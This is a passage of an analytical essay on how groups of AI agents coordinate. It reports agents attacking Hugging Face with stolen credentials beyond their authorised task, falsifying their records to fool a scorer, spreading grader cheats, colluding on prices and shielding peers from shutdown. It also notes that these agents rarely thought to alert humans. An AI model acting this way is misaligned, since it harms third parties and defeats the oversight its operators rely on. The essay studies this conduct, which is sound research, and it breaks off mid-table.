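In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents govern a simulated fishery. Each agent needs 7 fish per round. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls until it can supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents. The agents can propose laws, including laws that remove a member, and decide on them by majority vote. Removal actually ends an agent's participation instead of only being described in a prompt, but it has no effect outside the simulation.

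The agents often proposed removals but almost never approved them. In the main runs, across all levels of scarcity, 16.9% of proposals were laws shown to voters with a named victim, and only 1.6% of these passed. Agents were particularly reluctant to vote for their own removal. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for removal laws they had written 85% of the time when the law turned out to remove another agent, and 3% of the time when it removed its author. Seven of the eight models tested showed some preference of this kind.

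Rehm then kept one removal law fixed, asked models to vote on it, and added a short note to the prompt. Depending on the note, models' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5% (about 2 of 80 votes) to 91% (about 73 of 80). Notes about duty to the community raised approval of self-removal much more than approval of removing a peer. The notes had a very large effect when the lake couldn't feed everyone, but little effect when fish were plentiful.

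These votes are the clearest case of a described cost, because nothing happened to the model after it voted. They are good evidence that framing changes what models say they would accept, but much weaker evidence that models would follow through. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that self-sacrifice is a fixed trait of a model. The July agents read many messages about the collective and the hundreds of agents they could save, and such messages might have had a similar effect on an agent that thought its situation was desperate.

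Rehm also gave some groups a starting reserve of 100 units, which they could distribute by law. Proposals to remove members almost disappeared, and in 10 of 40 runs all five agents reached the end, although the lake could feed only four. The agents were much less interested in sacrificing anyone once they could see an alternative. In July, many agents wrongly thought they had no alternative.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

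Researchers have also tested peer preservation, in which a model tries to stop people from shutting down another model. According to Rehm, earlier work found that models will sabotage an operator's attempt to shut down a peer when doing so has no material downside for them.

A model that protected another from shutdown without giving anything up would be a serious safety problem, but it wouldn't be sacrificing itself. It would only have to prefer that the other model keeps running. It might care about the other model, object to shutdowns in general, or think it needs the other model for its task. Cassel and colleagues point out that an agent that regards shutdown as harmful may have a motive to shield others from it. They add that nobody has yet shown a link in current models between concern for other models' welfare and this kind of collusion.

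A test of self-sacrifice would have to make an agent give something up to protect another. For example, the agent might have to fail its own task to keep the other running, or accept being shut down in the other's place. Researchers could then gradually increase what the agent has to give up and see when it stops protecting the other. They would also need to check what the agent believed it was giving up, since an agent that thinks it has already failed may believe it has little to lose.

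## How do agents persuade one another, and does it resemble a cult?

Most of the July agents that agreed to risk their runs did so after another agent asked them to. PHASEONE[big] delegated much of this recruiting to agents that still had long runs ahead of them. These recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and tried to talk them into experiments. For the tripwire project alone, Wijk and colleagues identified three agents that PHASEONE[big] had put in charge of finding volunteers.

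Several commentators have called the group cult-like. The comparison fits the recruiters' appeals and the way agents deferred to the board. But agents could also ignore the board without any known penalty, and they often corrected one another, which makes the group less like a cult.

### How recruiters asked

A recruiter could push hard. The message to KAM1196A reminded it that it had made a promise, that it was poisoned and that it could save hundreds of others. All three points reappeared in KAM1196A's reasoning, which includes the line "continuity and fairness says go".

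KAM1196A must already have known about its promise, and it probably knew it was poisoned, so the message contained little new information. If the message made a difference, it was probably because it brought up the promise just as KAM1196A was hesitating. In *Influence* (1984), the psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a similar pattern in people, who find it harder to back out of a request once they have agreed to it. This can work on an agent even if it feels no embarrassment, because it can reread its earlier promise, and a model that learned from human writing may tend to continue the text as someone who keeps promises would.

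The recruiter, ARVO36861B, probably believed its claim that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. The claim was false, but most agents on the board seem to have believed it too. An agent can therefore talk another into a bad decision without deceiving it, as long as both hold the same mistaken belief.

In a gentler request, one agent told a test subject to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", which left the choice to the subject. The message to EARLY[big] was blunter, and its published part, "GO ... SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", gives no reason. None of the published requests contains a threat.

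Wijk and colleagues don't report how many agents the recruiters approached or how many refused. Their examples show that agents sometimes agreed after being pressured, but not how often pressure worked.

### Why agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew mostly without recruiters. Wijk and colleagues used a model to label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July.

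| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

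The categories overlap, and agents have between three and four labels on average, so a label shows only that the model found some sign of that reason. When the model had to pick one main reason per agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check any of this carefully.

Even with a fairly large error, most of these agents seem to have joined because they expected to find something useful. Three quarters are not labelled as having an assignment. Elsewhere in their report, Wijk and colleagues explain the joining partly by "a general inclination to help their 'peers'", which is less prominent in the labels. Both the explanation and the labels could be right if agents were inclined to help but seldom wrote this down.

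The timing also suggests that more agents joined because of a success than because of requests. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until 38148c found a way to get private data, and hundreds then joined within hours. MARB051, for example, reasoned that the discovery mattered more than its current project and switched.

Many of these agents had only a vague idea of what they would gain. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators, hoped other agents' records might contain "novel exploration" even if those agents had all failed. It added that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

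Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* compares the agents to people swept up in a mob, who justify their actions by pointing to what their peers are doing. The best evidence for this is an agent's admission that the attack is outside its intended scope, followed by: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent had already joined the attack, so the line shows peers influencing its decision to stay, not its decision to join. The table can't show how common this was because none of its seven labels covers following the crowd.

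An agent can also follow a crowd for a sensible reason. If hundreds of others have moved to one project, they may know something about it, though their move is poor evidence if they are all copying one another.

### Hesitation, refusal and silence

Agents often recognised that they had no permission for what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found none in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

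These doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided that doing so posed serious ethical risks and left the machines alone, but it kept using stolen login details to look around.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It inferred that another agent was probably behind some malicious datasets, judged this to be malicious activity and stayed away. OpenAI also reports that some agents declined. At most about 50 of the 533 established agents on the board never joined the attack, and some of those may have been busy with other work or reached the end of their runs.

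Almost no agents considered telling a human. GPT-5.6 Sol searched all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered or tried it and flagged ten passages. Wijk and colleagues judged 3 to 6 of these to be real examples, less than 0.5% of the agents, and none of those agents did more than consider it.

One agent thought that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user." A third thought it had no way to report anything outside its environment. None of them looked for a way, although the agents were very good at finding unintended routes to the internet. One had found a way to send email and considered using it to ask a researcher for access to a dataset. Using that account to warn somebody would also have been unauthorised, but an agent already using stolen credentials had less reason to let this stop it.

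Nearly all the agents seem never to have considered reporting, and none of the recorded reasons for their silence mentions protecting other agents. In a pact of silence, agents would consider reporting and decide against it for the group's sake. Not considering it at all could be just as dangerous, but it suggests a different remedy. A developer could give agents an obvious way to report problems and train them to use it.

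Some agents reported problems to the board instead. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called on the others to contain the problem urgently. Wijk and colleagues say that such agents treated the board as a reasonable authority.

An agent could also treat the lack of objections on the board as permission to act. One agent with access to a cloud computing service noted that nobody had posted a HOLD and that nothing on the board forbade using the login details outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to, though the service's owner had not given permission.

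### Who called it a cult?

CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* has a subheading about "cult-like" language and quotes a software engineer who called the messages "very hivemind/cult like". The physicist Mano Singham goes further in his title, *The Hugging Face episode reveals cult-like behavior of AI agents* (2026).

Others make different comparisons. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm of agents to a bee colony, which may be "better viewed as having one single mind". In *Yes, we should be very worried about the Hugging Face hack*, Ingram quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares the tripwire volunteers to surrounded soldiers testing an escape route for their platoon.

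These analogies suggest different causes. Bees act together without persuasion. Patel's soldiers volunteer because the whole platoon is in danger. A cult has to win people over and keep them, so the cult comparison is useful only if the board had a similar effect on agents.

Some critics object to describing agents in human terms at all. Patel has also written of successive AI "civilisations". The mathematician Ann Dooms called this "a clever move" because it brought him attention, according to her university, VUB. Rao describes a dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security sceptics who see poorly isolated software, exposed credentials and an irresponsible test.

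Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, defends using ordinary words such as "goal" and "peer". In an interview that Ingram quotes, she appeals to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as having goals when this helps to predict what it will do. This is a good reason to say that an agent wanted information about the scorer, but the claim that the agent belonged to a cult is much more specific and needs its own evidence.

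The agents' vocabulary is weak evidence that they resemble a cult. "Permadeath" comes from video games, where it means a dead character can't come back, and "oracle" is a common computing term for something that answers questions. Agents also wrote their messages as folder names, which forced them to be brief. Without the capital letters and underscores, some of the more alarming messages would read like instructions for a risky software test.

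### How well the comparison holds

Scholars of religion often avoid the word "cult" because it condemns a group rather than describing it, and some writers use "high-control group" instead. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave the best-known account of how such groups work in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), based on interviews with people who had gone through political "re-education" in China. He lists eight features, including control over what members hear and say, a doctrine that nobody may question, jargon that cuts off thought, and a claim to decide who has the right to exist.

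The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied early American communes in *Commitment and Community* (1972). The communes that lasted were more likely to demand sacrifices and investments that members couldn't get back, which made leaving harder.

Their work suggests looking for five things in the July group:

- members who put the group's good above their own
- pressure to keep commitments
- a group that replaces outsiders as the authority
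- beliefs that survive contrary evidence
- penalties for dissent

**The group's good.** Agents cared about the group to some extent, but they seldom had to choose between the group and a run that was going well. KAM1196A reasoned that "We should obey collective", and EARLY[big] called its sacrifice rational. But most volunteers had little left to lose, and almost every agent labelled in the attack had a reason of its own for joining.

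**Commitments.** ARVO36861B's "please honor commit" clearly matches the way cults use commitments, but it is one message to one agent, and nobody knows how typical it was. The agents' commitments also differed from those in Kanter's communes. An agent that shared its findings still had them, and it could stop helping at any time. Only a few experiments, such as those that could permanently crash an agent, were impossible to undo.

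**Authority** is the best match. Agents asked the board for consent, reported dangers to it and took its silence as permission. But unlike Lifton's groups, the board didn't control what agents heard. Many agents could reach the open internet, and they could still read their original instructions. They often quoted the limits of their task correctly before ignoring them. One agent considered keeping a method secret from the board until it had finished using it, because it worried that a rush of other agents would get the opening closed.

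The agents spent days trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their flags, but no such check existed. Their instructions and the benchmark's paper gave them decent reasons to believe in it at first. Agents then passed the belief on through the board. When PHASEONE[big] arrived, PHASEONE10841 told it that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that the scorer would make this check.

The belief soon affected how the agents treated one another, although being poisoned made no difference to the scorer. They sorted themselves into poisoned and unpoisoned agents. Recruiters asked poisoned agents to run the dangerous experiments, while others warned newcomers not to look at their flags. When an unpoisoned agent asked about a new technique for faking results, the agent that had developed it advised the newcomer not to try it with its real flag yet, because an agent that hadn't seen its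 flag was "more valuable". The sociologists William and Dorothy Thomas described this general pattern in 1928, when they wrote that situations people define as real are real in their consequences.

The word "poisoned" therefore worked partly like the cult jargon Lifton describes, because it reduced an unproven theory about the scorer to a single label. An agent that called itself poisoned had already accepted the theory and might not think to question it.

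But the belief survived mainly because agents could hardly test it. Each agent's run had ended by the time the scorer judged it. There is no known case of anyone showing the board good evidence against the check and having that evidence rejected.

The agents did give up several beliefs they could test. Other agents quickly debunked OUR057A's forecast of a wave of restarts. Agents also reported restarts without a memory shortage, which weakened support for the theory that such shortages caused them. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack, though it told others this was unlikely. The agents it sent to check found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] seems to have lost interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

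The agents weren't always so careful. An agent called ARC23991NEW saw two large waves of restarts and predicted a third from the single interval between them. It persuaded other agents to bring their plans forward, but no wave came when it had predicted. Bad reasoning from so little evidence is common outside cults, and the agents could find out within hours that the forecast was wrong.

**Dissent.** Wijk and colleagues report no punishment of agents that refused, objected or broke the rules. After 38148c vetoed the email to a researcher, the agent that had proposed it wrote "Clear VETO, do not email. Good." This veto limited how the group attacked but didn't challenge the attack itself, so it shows only that agents would accept some kinds of objection. The agent that refused to take part at all is a better test, and Wijk and colleagues report no retaliation against it. Another agent noticed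 that many others were ignoring a HOLD but decided to keep to it, which suggests that ignoring one had no serious consequences.

Wijk and colleagues didn't search specifically for punishment, so they may have missed some. But their searches found conflicts between agents, and regular punishment of dissenters would have been hard to miss. There were also few ways to punish an agent on the board. No one there could dismiss an agent, an agent that wanted to leave could stop reading, and banning one would have been difficult because anyone could post under any name.

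The first feature of cults that Lifton listed in a later essay is a charismatic leader whom members come to worship. The July group had coordinators, but they changed from project to project, and the attack went ahead under agents other than PHASEONE[big].

The cult comparison therefore best explains a few exchanges between recruiters and volunteers, and the agents' habit of asking the board what they were allowed to do. It explains much less about why hundreds of agents stayed. They seem to have stayed only because the board was useful, they faced a common obstacle and they were inclined to work together.

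Most human recruits to a cult start out disagreeing with it, whereas about 95% of the July agents were copies of one model. Two copies that read the same message may reach the same conclusion without either persuading the other. Experiments can help distinguish persuasion from independent agreement, because researchers can control what each agent knows and hears.

### Conventions and committed minorities

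In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how language models settle on a shared convention in populations of 24 to 200 agents. In each game, two agents each picked a name from the same list without communicating. They gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent games, and the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a larger population.

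The populations nevertheless settled on a single name. An agent that happens to match its partner on a name has a reason to try that name again, which makes the name more likely to succeed for others. Small random differences can therefore grow until all the agents agree. The researchers also found that populations could favour certain names even when individual agents, tested before playing any games, showed no preference.

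They then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. A large enough group of these agents could switch the whole population to that name. The size needed ranged from a few per cent of the population to more than half, depending on the model and the names.

The spread of mailboxes in July looks fairly similar. One agent's mailbox went unused, but another's caught on, and agents then copied it because others were already using mailboxes. No leader had to impose the practice. Given the experiment, this looks like ordinary coordination, which doesn't require devotion to a group or even knowledge that the group exists.

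This is much weaker evidence about sacrifice, because an agent loses nothing by changing names once enough others have changed, and it then earns more points by conforming. A volunteer that crashes its own environment doesn't earn more by following the others. A small committed minority may therefore be able to change how agents label their messages but not to persuade them to give up their own chances of success.

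### Conformity

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing several actors agree on an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often if even one other person gave the right answer.

Language models conform too. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues showed models the answers of a majority before asking them a question. All the models conformed to some degree, and more so when they had been less certain of their own answer. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng, Chen and Wang found that the size of the majority and the length of the interaction also affect conformity, and that asking a model to reflect on its answer can reduce it.

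These studies would predict a lot of conformity among the July agents. The agents couldn't see the scorer, many had tasks that seemed impossible, and they had days to read one another's messages. The reported vetoes also fit Asch's result about a single dissenter, although a veto on the board was an explicit instruction as well as a different opinion.

Agents are sometimes right to go along with a majority. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, so an agent does well to follow it. But if the five are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and a unanimous vote is no better evidence than one agent's answer.

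This probably explains much of why the false belief about the scorer lasted. Hundreds of agents seemed to agree that the scorer would check their methods. Most of them were copies of HPIM with the same kind of instructions, and they had either read the same paper or heard the claim from an agent that had. Their agreement was little better as evidence than one agent's reading of one paper, but a newcomer could easily mistake it for independent judgements by many agents.

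### Training an agent to persuade

Hsing and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to persuade. They had a larger model play 10,000 simulated games across five scenarios, including climate policy and a pandemic. They kept the examples in which it cooperated and gave principled reasons for doing so, and discarded reasoning based on retaliation. They then trained Qwen3-14B on these examples and placed copies of it in teams with untrained agents.

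One trained agent in a team of five more than doubled the cooperation rate, to 62.2%. With more trained agents, it rose to over 95%. A trained Qwen agent also influenced other kinds of model. Adding one to teams of Llama agents raised their cooperation rate from about 65% to 92%. Teams of Mistral agents were harder to influence and didn't reliably pass 80% until they had three trained agents.

The researchers also compared how untrained agents meant to vote before the discussion with how they voted afterwards. With one trained agent present, 61 votes moved towards cooperation and 28 moved away from it. With four trained agents, 37 moved towards it and none moved away. This comparison is close to the test of persuasion that is rarely possible with the July records.

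Their other test of persuasion is harder to interpret. They let the trained agents state a vote but not argue for it, and the cooperation rate fell to 38% with one trained agent and 50% with three or four. But three agents are a majority of five, so if they always voted to cooperate, their team would cooperate every time, even without arguing. The 50% could be an average of a team that always cooperates and an opposing team that never does, or the silenced agents may sometimes have voted not to cooperate. Either way, the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much the arguments mattered.

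Hsing and colleagues also moved the trained model to Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents trade two resources to survive. Agents completed 91.5% of their trades when all 100 ran on the trained model, and 21.6% when all 100 ran on the untrained one. The training therefore carried over to a new setting, but because the two kinds of agent never met, the experiment didn't test whether trained agents can persuade untrained ones there.

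When the researchers replaced the trained agents in a cooperative team with untrained ones, the habit of cooperating only partly survived. The discussion disappeared from the agents' prompts after every round, which probably made it harder for a norm to last. On the July board, old messages stayed where newcomers could read them, so an argument could still influence them after the agent that wrote it had stopped running.

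An agent that has learned to answer objections and appeal to everyone's welfare could probably argue for cheating as well as for cooperation, though Hsing and colleagues trained theirs only to argue for cooperation. They also found that a strong model prompted to promote cooperation could do even better than the trained agent. A capable model may therefore need no special training to become a persuasive recruiter, only an assignment like the ones PHASEONE[big] handed out.

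### Did agents invent their own religions?

Reports of agents founding religions go back at least to *Project Sid* (2024), in which the company Altera placed groups of language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took up different jobs and voted on taxes. In a simulation with 500 agents, some began to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster.

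Altera introduced the religion, Pastafarianism, which people had invented in 2005. It gave 20 of the agents the role of priests with a strong wish to convert others, then tracked the religion's spread by searching the other agents' writing for words such as "Pastafarian" and "Spaghetti Monster". This shows that a topic can spread through a large group of agents in conversation, but an agent can mention the Spaghetti Monster without adopting a belief or giving anything up for one.

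A more famous case comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. Within days, accounts were promoting "Crustafarianism", a religion with scriptures about memory and the moulting of shells. One agent's owner said it had founded the religion while he slept. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* opens by telling readers that their assistant "joined a cult" overnight, and repeats the claim that only autonomous agents post on the site.

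That claim was wrong. In February 2026, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database exposed. About 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check that an agent was an AI, so a person could post while posing as one. Even a real agent had an owner who could choose its personality and tell it what to write about.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to separate what agents did on their own from what people prompted them to do. Agents on Moltbook typically woke up at regular intervals to read and post, and human prompting breaks this rhythm. Li used the timing of posts to estimate which accounts were running by themselves, then traced six of the phenomena that had made the site famous. None had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Three were traced to accounts whose irregular timing suggested human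 involvement, and the evidence on the other three was mixed or too thin.

There is no good evidence that agents on Moltbook came up with a religion without human help. A model can easily produce jokes about lobsters and scripture when someone asks it to play a part. Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote a particular post, though, since an owner might prompt an agent to visit the site and let it decide what to do there.

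The July message board reminded Ingram of Moltbook, though he calls Moltbook a "pseudo-AI social-media sideshow" by comparison. The evidence supports his comparison. Wijk and colleagues could trace nearly all the messages they sampled to agents in their transcripts, and no person had asked those agents to form a group. The researchers describe mailboxes, vetoes and signed messages, but no gods or scriptures.

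## Do groups of agents deceive together?

Suppose one agent in a group finds a way to fake a pass on its task. If others see the trick work and copy it, cheating spreads by imitation, even if the first agent never meant to help anyone. If several agents divide the work of building a better fake, they are jointly trying to mislead the scorer, and also the people running the test if they work together to hide what they did from them.

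Experiments show clearly that cheating can spread by imitation. The July incident is good evidence that agents will work together to mislead a scorer. There is very little evidence of agents jointly misleading people, though investigators could have missed some cases.

### Cheats and whistleblowers among 100 agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind were studying how agents collaborate when they found cheating spreading among them. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri and colleagues gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 maths problems, from simple exercises to unproved conjectures. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, reports that the agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of every proof the automated grader accepted.

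The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit. The warning was untrue. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, only the grader enforced the rule, and it had flaws.

The agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a way to make the grader accept a fake proof. The library displayed the fakes alongside the real proofs, so agents that looked there for good techniques learned how to cheat. Within 27 minutes, the group had used fake proofs to pass the other 34 problems.

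| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Only 38% of the agents noticed that they could cheat. About two in five of those did, or 14% of all the agents, and the rest objected. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

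Nobody had told the agents to cheat, and they had little reason to do it for one another. Once an agent's proof was accepted, the problem closed to all the others, so every accepted fake took a problem away from agents still working on it honestly. This pushed some agents that had been honest to start cheating. One noticed that other agents went unpunished and decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another saw the problems running out and wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

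Some agents shared the cheat in messages, which comes closer to joint deception. But most of what Clark describes looks like agents competing and copying a trick that had worked for their rivals. The grader gave credit to whichever agent submitted a fake, so individual competition is enough to explain the cheating without any loyalty to the group.

The whistleblowers tried hard to stop the cheating. An agent called prover-beta checked the library, warned three others privately, filed reports demanding disqualifications and said it would prove nothing more until the organisers dealt with the problem. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the cheat worked but declined to use it. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

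The agents had no power to enforce the rule, so none of this worked. They couldn't challenge an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Their reports went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run, and even if the organisers had read them, they would have had only 27 minutes to respond.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that groups of agents need ways to settle disputes and penalise repeated cheating more heavily. They also defend open communication, because the library and the bulletin board let honest agents discover the fakes. According to tbreak, they contrast this with recent cases in which agents used hidden channels and few objected.

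Openness may not be the main reason the DeepMind agents behaved so differently from the July agents. The DeepMind agents had an explicit rule against cheating and a channel for complaints, and they ran on a different model. They also lost out when others cheated, whereas the July agents hoped to benefit from one another's discoveries, so some of the whistleblowing may have been a response to unfair competition. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment, keeping problems open after the first accepted proof, and seeing whether as many agents complained.

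### When agents see that breaking a rule pays

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) controlled how easily a forbidden choice could succeed. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided separately whether to "collude". If enough of them did, their capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had chosen and the result. The models' weights stayed the same, so the agents could learn only from this record.

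The researchers used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and trained two further versions of it not to collude. One version learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers (DPO). The other learned by reinforcement (GRPO), with a reward of 1 for not colluding and 0.1 for colluding. When four colluders were enough to succeed, the training made a large difference at first.

| Version of the model | Initial collusion rate |
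|---|---|
| No training against collusion | 76.8% |
| DPO | 57.1% |
| GRPO | 35.7% |

These rates exactly match 43, 32 and 20 choices out of 56. The researchers designed seven versions of the game, so the figures probably come from eight agents playing each version once. The sample is small, but the gap between 43 and 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect of the training then wore off. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged more agents to join, and collusion rates rose over the three rounds in all versions of the model. When success required six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents, and collusion often fell to almost zero by the last round. In one example with GRPO-trained agents and a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Agents that had been cautious at first cited the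 earlier success when they changed their minds.

However, unusually many agents in that group colluded at the start. At the average rate of 35.7%, fewer than three of the eight GRPO-trained agents would have colluded, and the attempt would have failed. Training can therefore prevent a cascade by keeping the first few agents from succeeding, even if it does little to restrain agents that have already seen a success.

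"Collusion" is also a misleading name for what these agents did, which most people would call cooperation. In a prompt that Han and colleagues print, each agent has to choose whether to invest in a shared pool or keep its money, with the goal of maximising its final capital. Nobody instructs it to invest, but the game rewards investing if enough others do the same. Investing harms and deceives no one, and if enough agents invest, even those that kept their money gain 20%.

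The experiment is better evidence of imitation than of deception. Under that prompt's rules, an agent that expects seven others to invest gains nothing by becoming the eighth, because it will get its 20% either way. The last agents to join may have just been following the others.

Training held up better in another game from the same paper. Eight agents on two opposing sides negotiated over a number, such as a noise limit, and an agent broke its role if it failed to push the number in its own side's direction. Agents running an untrained Qwen model or GPT-4.1-mini broke their roles more often as the rounds went on. In 87 negotiations held out from training, a version trained with DPO rarely broke its role throughout. So watching other agents doesn't always undo a model's training.

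### Working together to fool the scorer

The July agents worked together to make illegitimate results look legitimate, partly by falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues report that at least a dozen agents helped develop ways to do this and nearly a hundred tried them. More than 15% of PHASEONE[big]'s assignments were directly about it. Agents checked one another's results, improved on them and shared them with the rest of the board.

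The investigators found small falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. At least 20% of the agents clearly considered tampering with their records. The share was around 50% in a looser search that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

This was a joint attempt to deceive, because the agents divided up the work and wrote down its purpose. OpenAI had not told them to deceive or rewarded them as a team during the test, but agents gave one another instructions, and each stood to gain from a method that worked.

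But the agents made little progress. Every falsified entry that Wijk and colleagues found was an obvious small test, and they saw no agent use a long series of false entries to pass off a fake result. Agents that had already seen their answers also wanted to remove the evidence from earlier in their records, but none seems to have done so by 13 July. Even a perfect forgery probably wouldn't have changed an agent's score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents had obtained their answers.

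Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to falsify its record, it was trying to fool the automated scorer. Agents also reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI, but reasoning about hiding from people was "very rare and weak". The agents also almost never considered alerting a human, so they seem to have given people very little thought.

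That is only partly reassuring, because a false record can mislead anyone who reads it. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the incident from the same transcripts that agents had been learning to falsify. A subtler forgery meant to fool a program could also have misled the investigators, even if the agent had never thought about them.

### Misleading people

The strongest examples of agents misleading people in July involved Hugging Face. One is the agent that gave malicious code a harmless-sounding description. Another agent had several stolen logins and used one from a well-established account to request access to a dataset, because it thought this would make approval more likely.

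The second agent seems to have made that choice alone. The malicious code comes closer to joint deception, but the agents that reportedly approved the submission may not have agreed to disguise it. Another agent considered keeping a method off the board, partly because posting it might get the flaw fixed. This suggests the agent wanted to avoid attention, but keeping the method off the board would also hide it from its fellow agents.

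Wijk and colleagues could have missed stronger cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's search for falsified entries missed some they knew about, including PHASEONE10841's. A skilful forgery would be harder to find than a clumsy one, and an agent might deceive someone without writing down that it meant to.

Their best argument against a large hidden deception is that they found only crude tests. If agents had learned to hide their deception completely, some of the attempts between those crude tests and full concealment should have left traces. OpenAI's own search for severe deception was still under way, but it hadn't found anything notable either. This evidence makes widespread deception unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few serious cases.

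Other evidence suggests that an agent might mislead people to protect another agent. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. An agent that supervises another may give it an inflated performance review if a bad one could get that agent shut down. The supervisor could mislead the person reading the review on its own, since the agent under review needn't contribute to the deception or even know about it.

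One possible case of joint deception occurred outside the laboratory. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. The maintainer presumably did not want malicious code, so the agents may have misrepresented it. This would count as joint deception only if at least two agents contributed to the false impression. It also matters whether anyone told them to get the code accepted.

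### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Agents can coordinate at other people's expense without deceiving anyone. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two agents running DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each was prompted to maximise its own profit. Neither was told to collude, and they couldn't send messages.

When the agents had to maximise long-run profit, prices settled about 22% above the competitive level, but when they had to maximise immediate profit, prices stayed at about that level. The competitive level is the point at which neither seller can earn more right away by changing only its own price. A seller maximising long-run profit has reason not to cut its price, because the cut may win customers now but start a price war later. The agents often mentioned this danger in their written reasoning.

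In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often prices ended above the competitive level. He repeated an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues using DeepSeek-V3.1, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each of two prompts. Both prompts set long-run profit as the goal and neither mentioned collusion. With the prompt that emphasised not undermining profitability, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs. With the prompt that stated that undercutting a competitor can increase sales, they did so in 29%. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, which used GPT-4, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level.

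Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They rewound finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war, and reran the simulations from there. The agent then set higher prices, so the notes did influence its behavior. Rao proposed a similar test for the chain of thought.

As in Anthropic's pricing experiment, each seller's own profit is enough to explain the high prices. High prices also don't require deception, because buyers can see what they are paying. The experiments are therefore good evidence that agents can find a mutually profitable arrangement on their own, but not that they will lie together to protect one.

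Garra tried three ways to bring prices down. A warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but didn't eliminate it. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller reduced them even further. These results, along with the DeepMind agents' response to their warning, suggest that telling agents not to do something works less well than removing the incentive to do it.

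### Do mixed groups do better?

A group of different models might be safer than copies of one model, which may miss the same problems and misbehave in the same situations. Keppo and colleagues found that some kinds of difference between models helped much more than others.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
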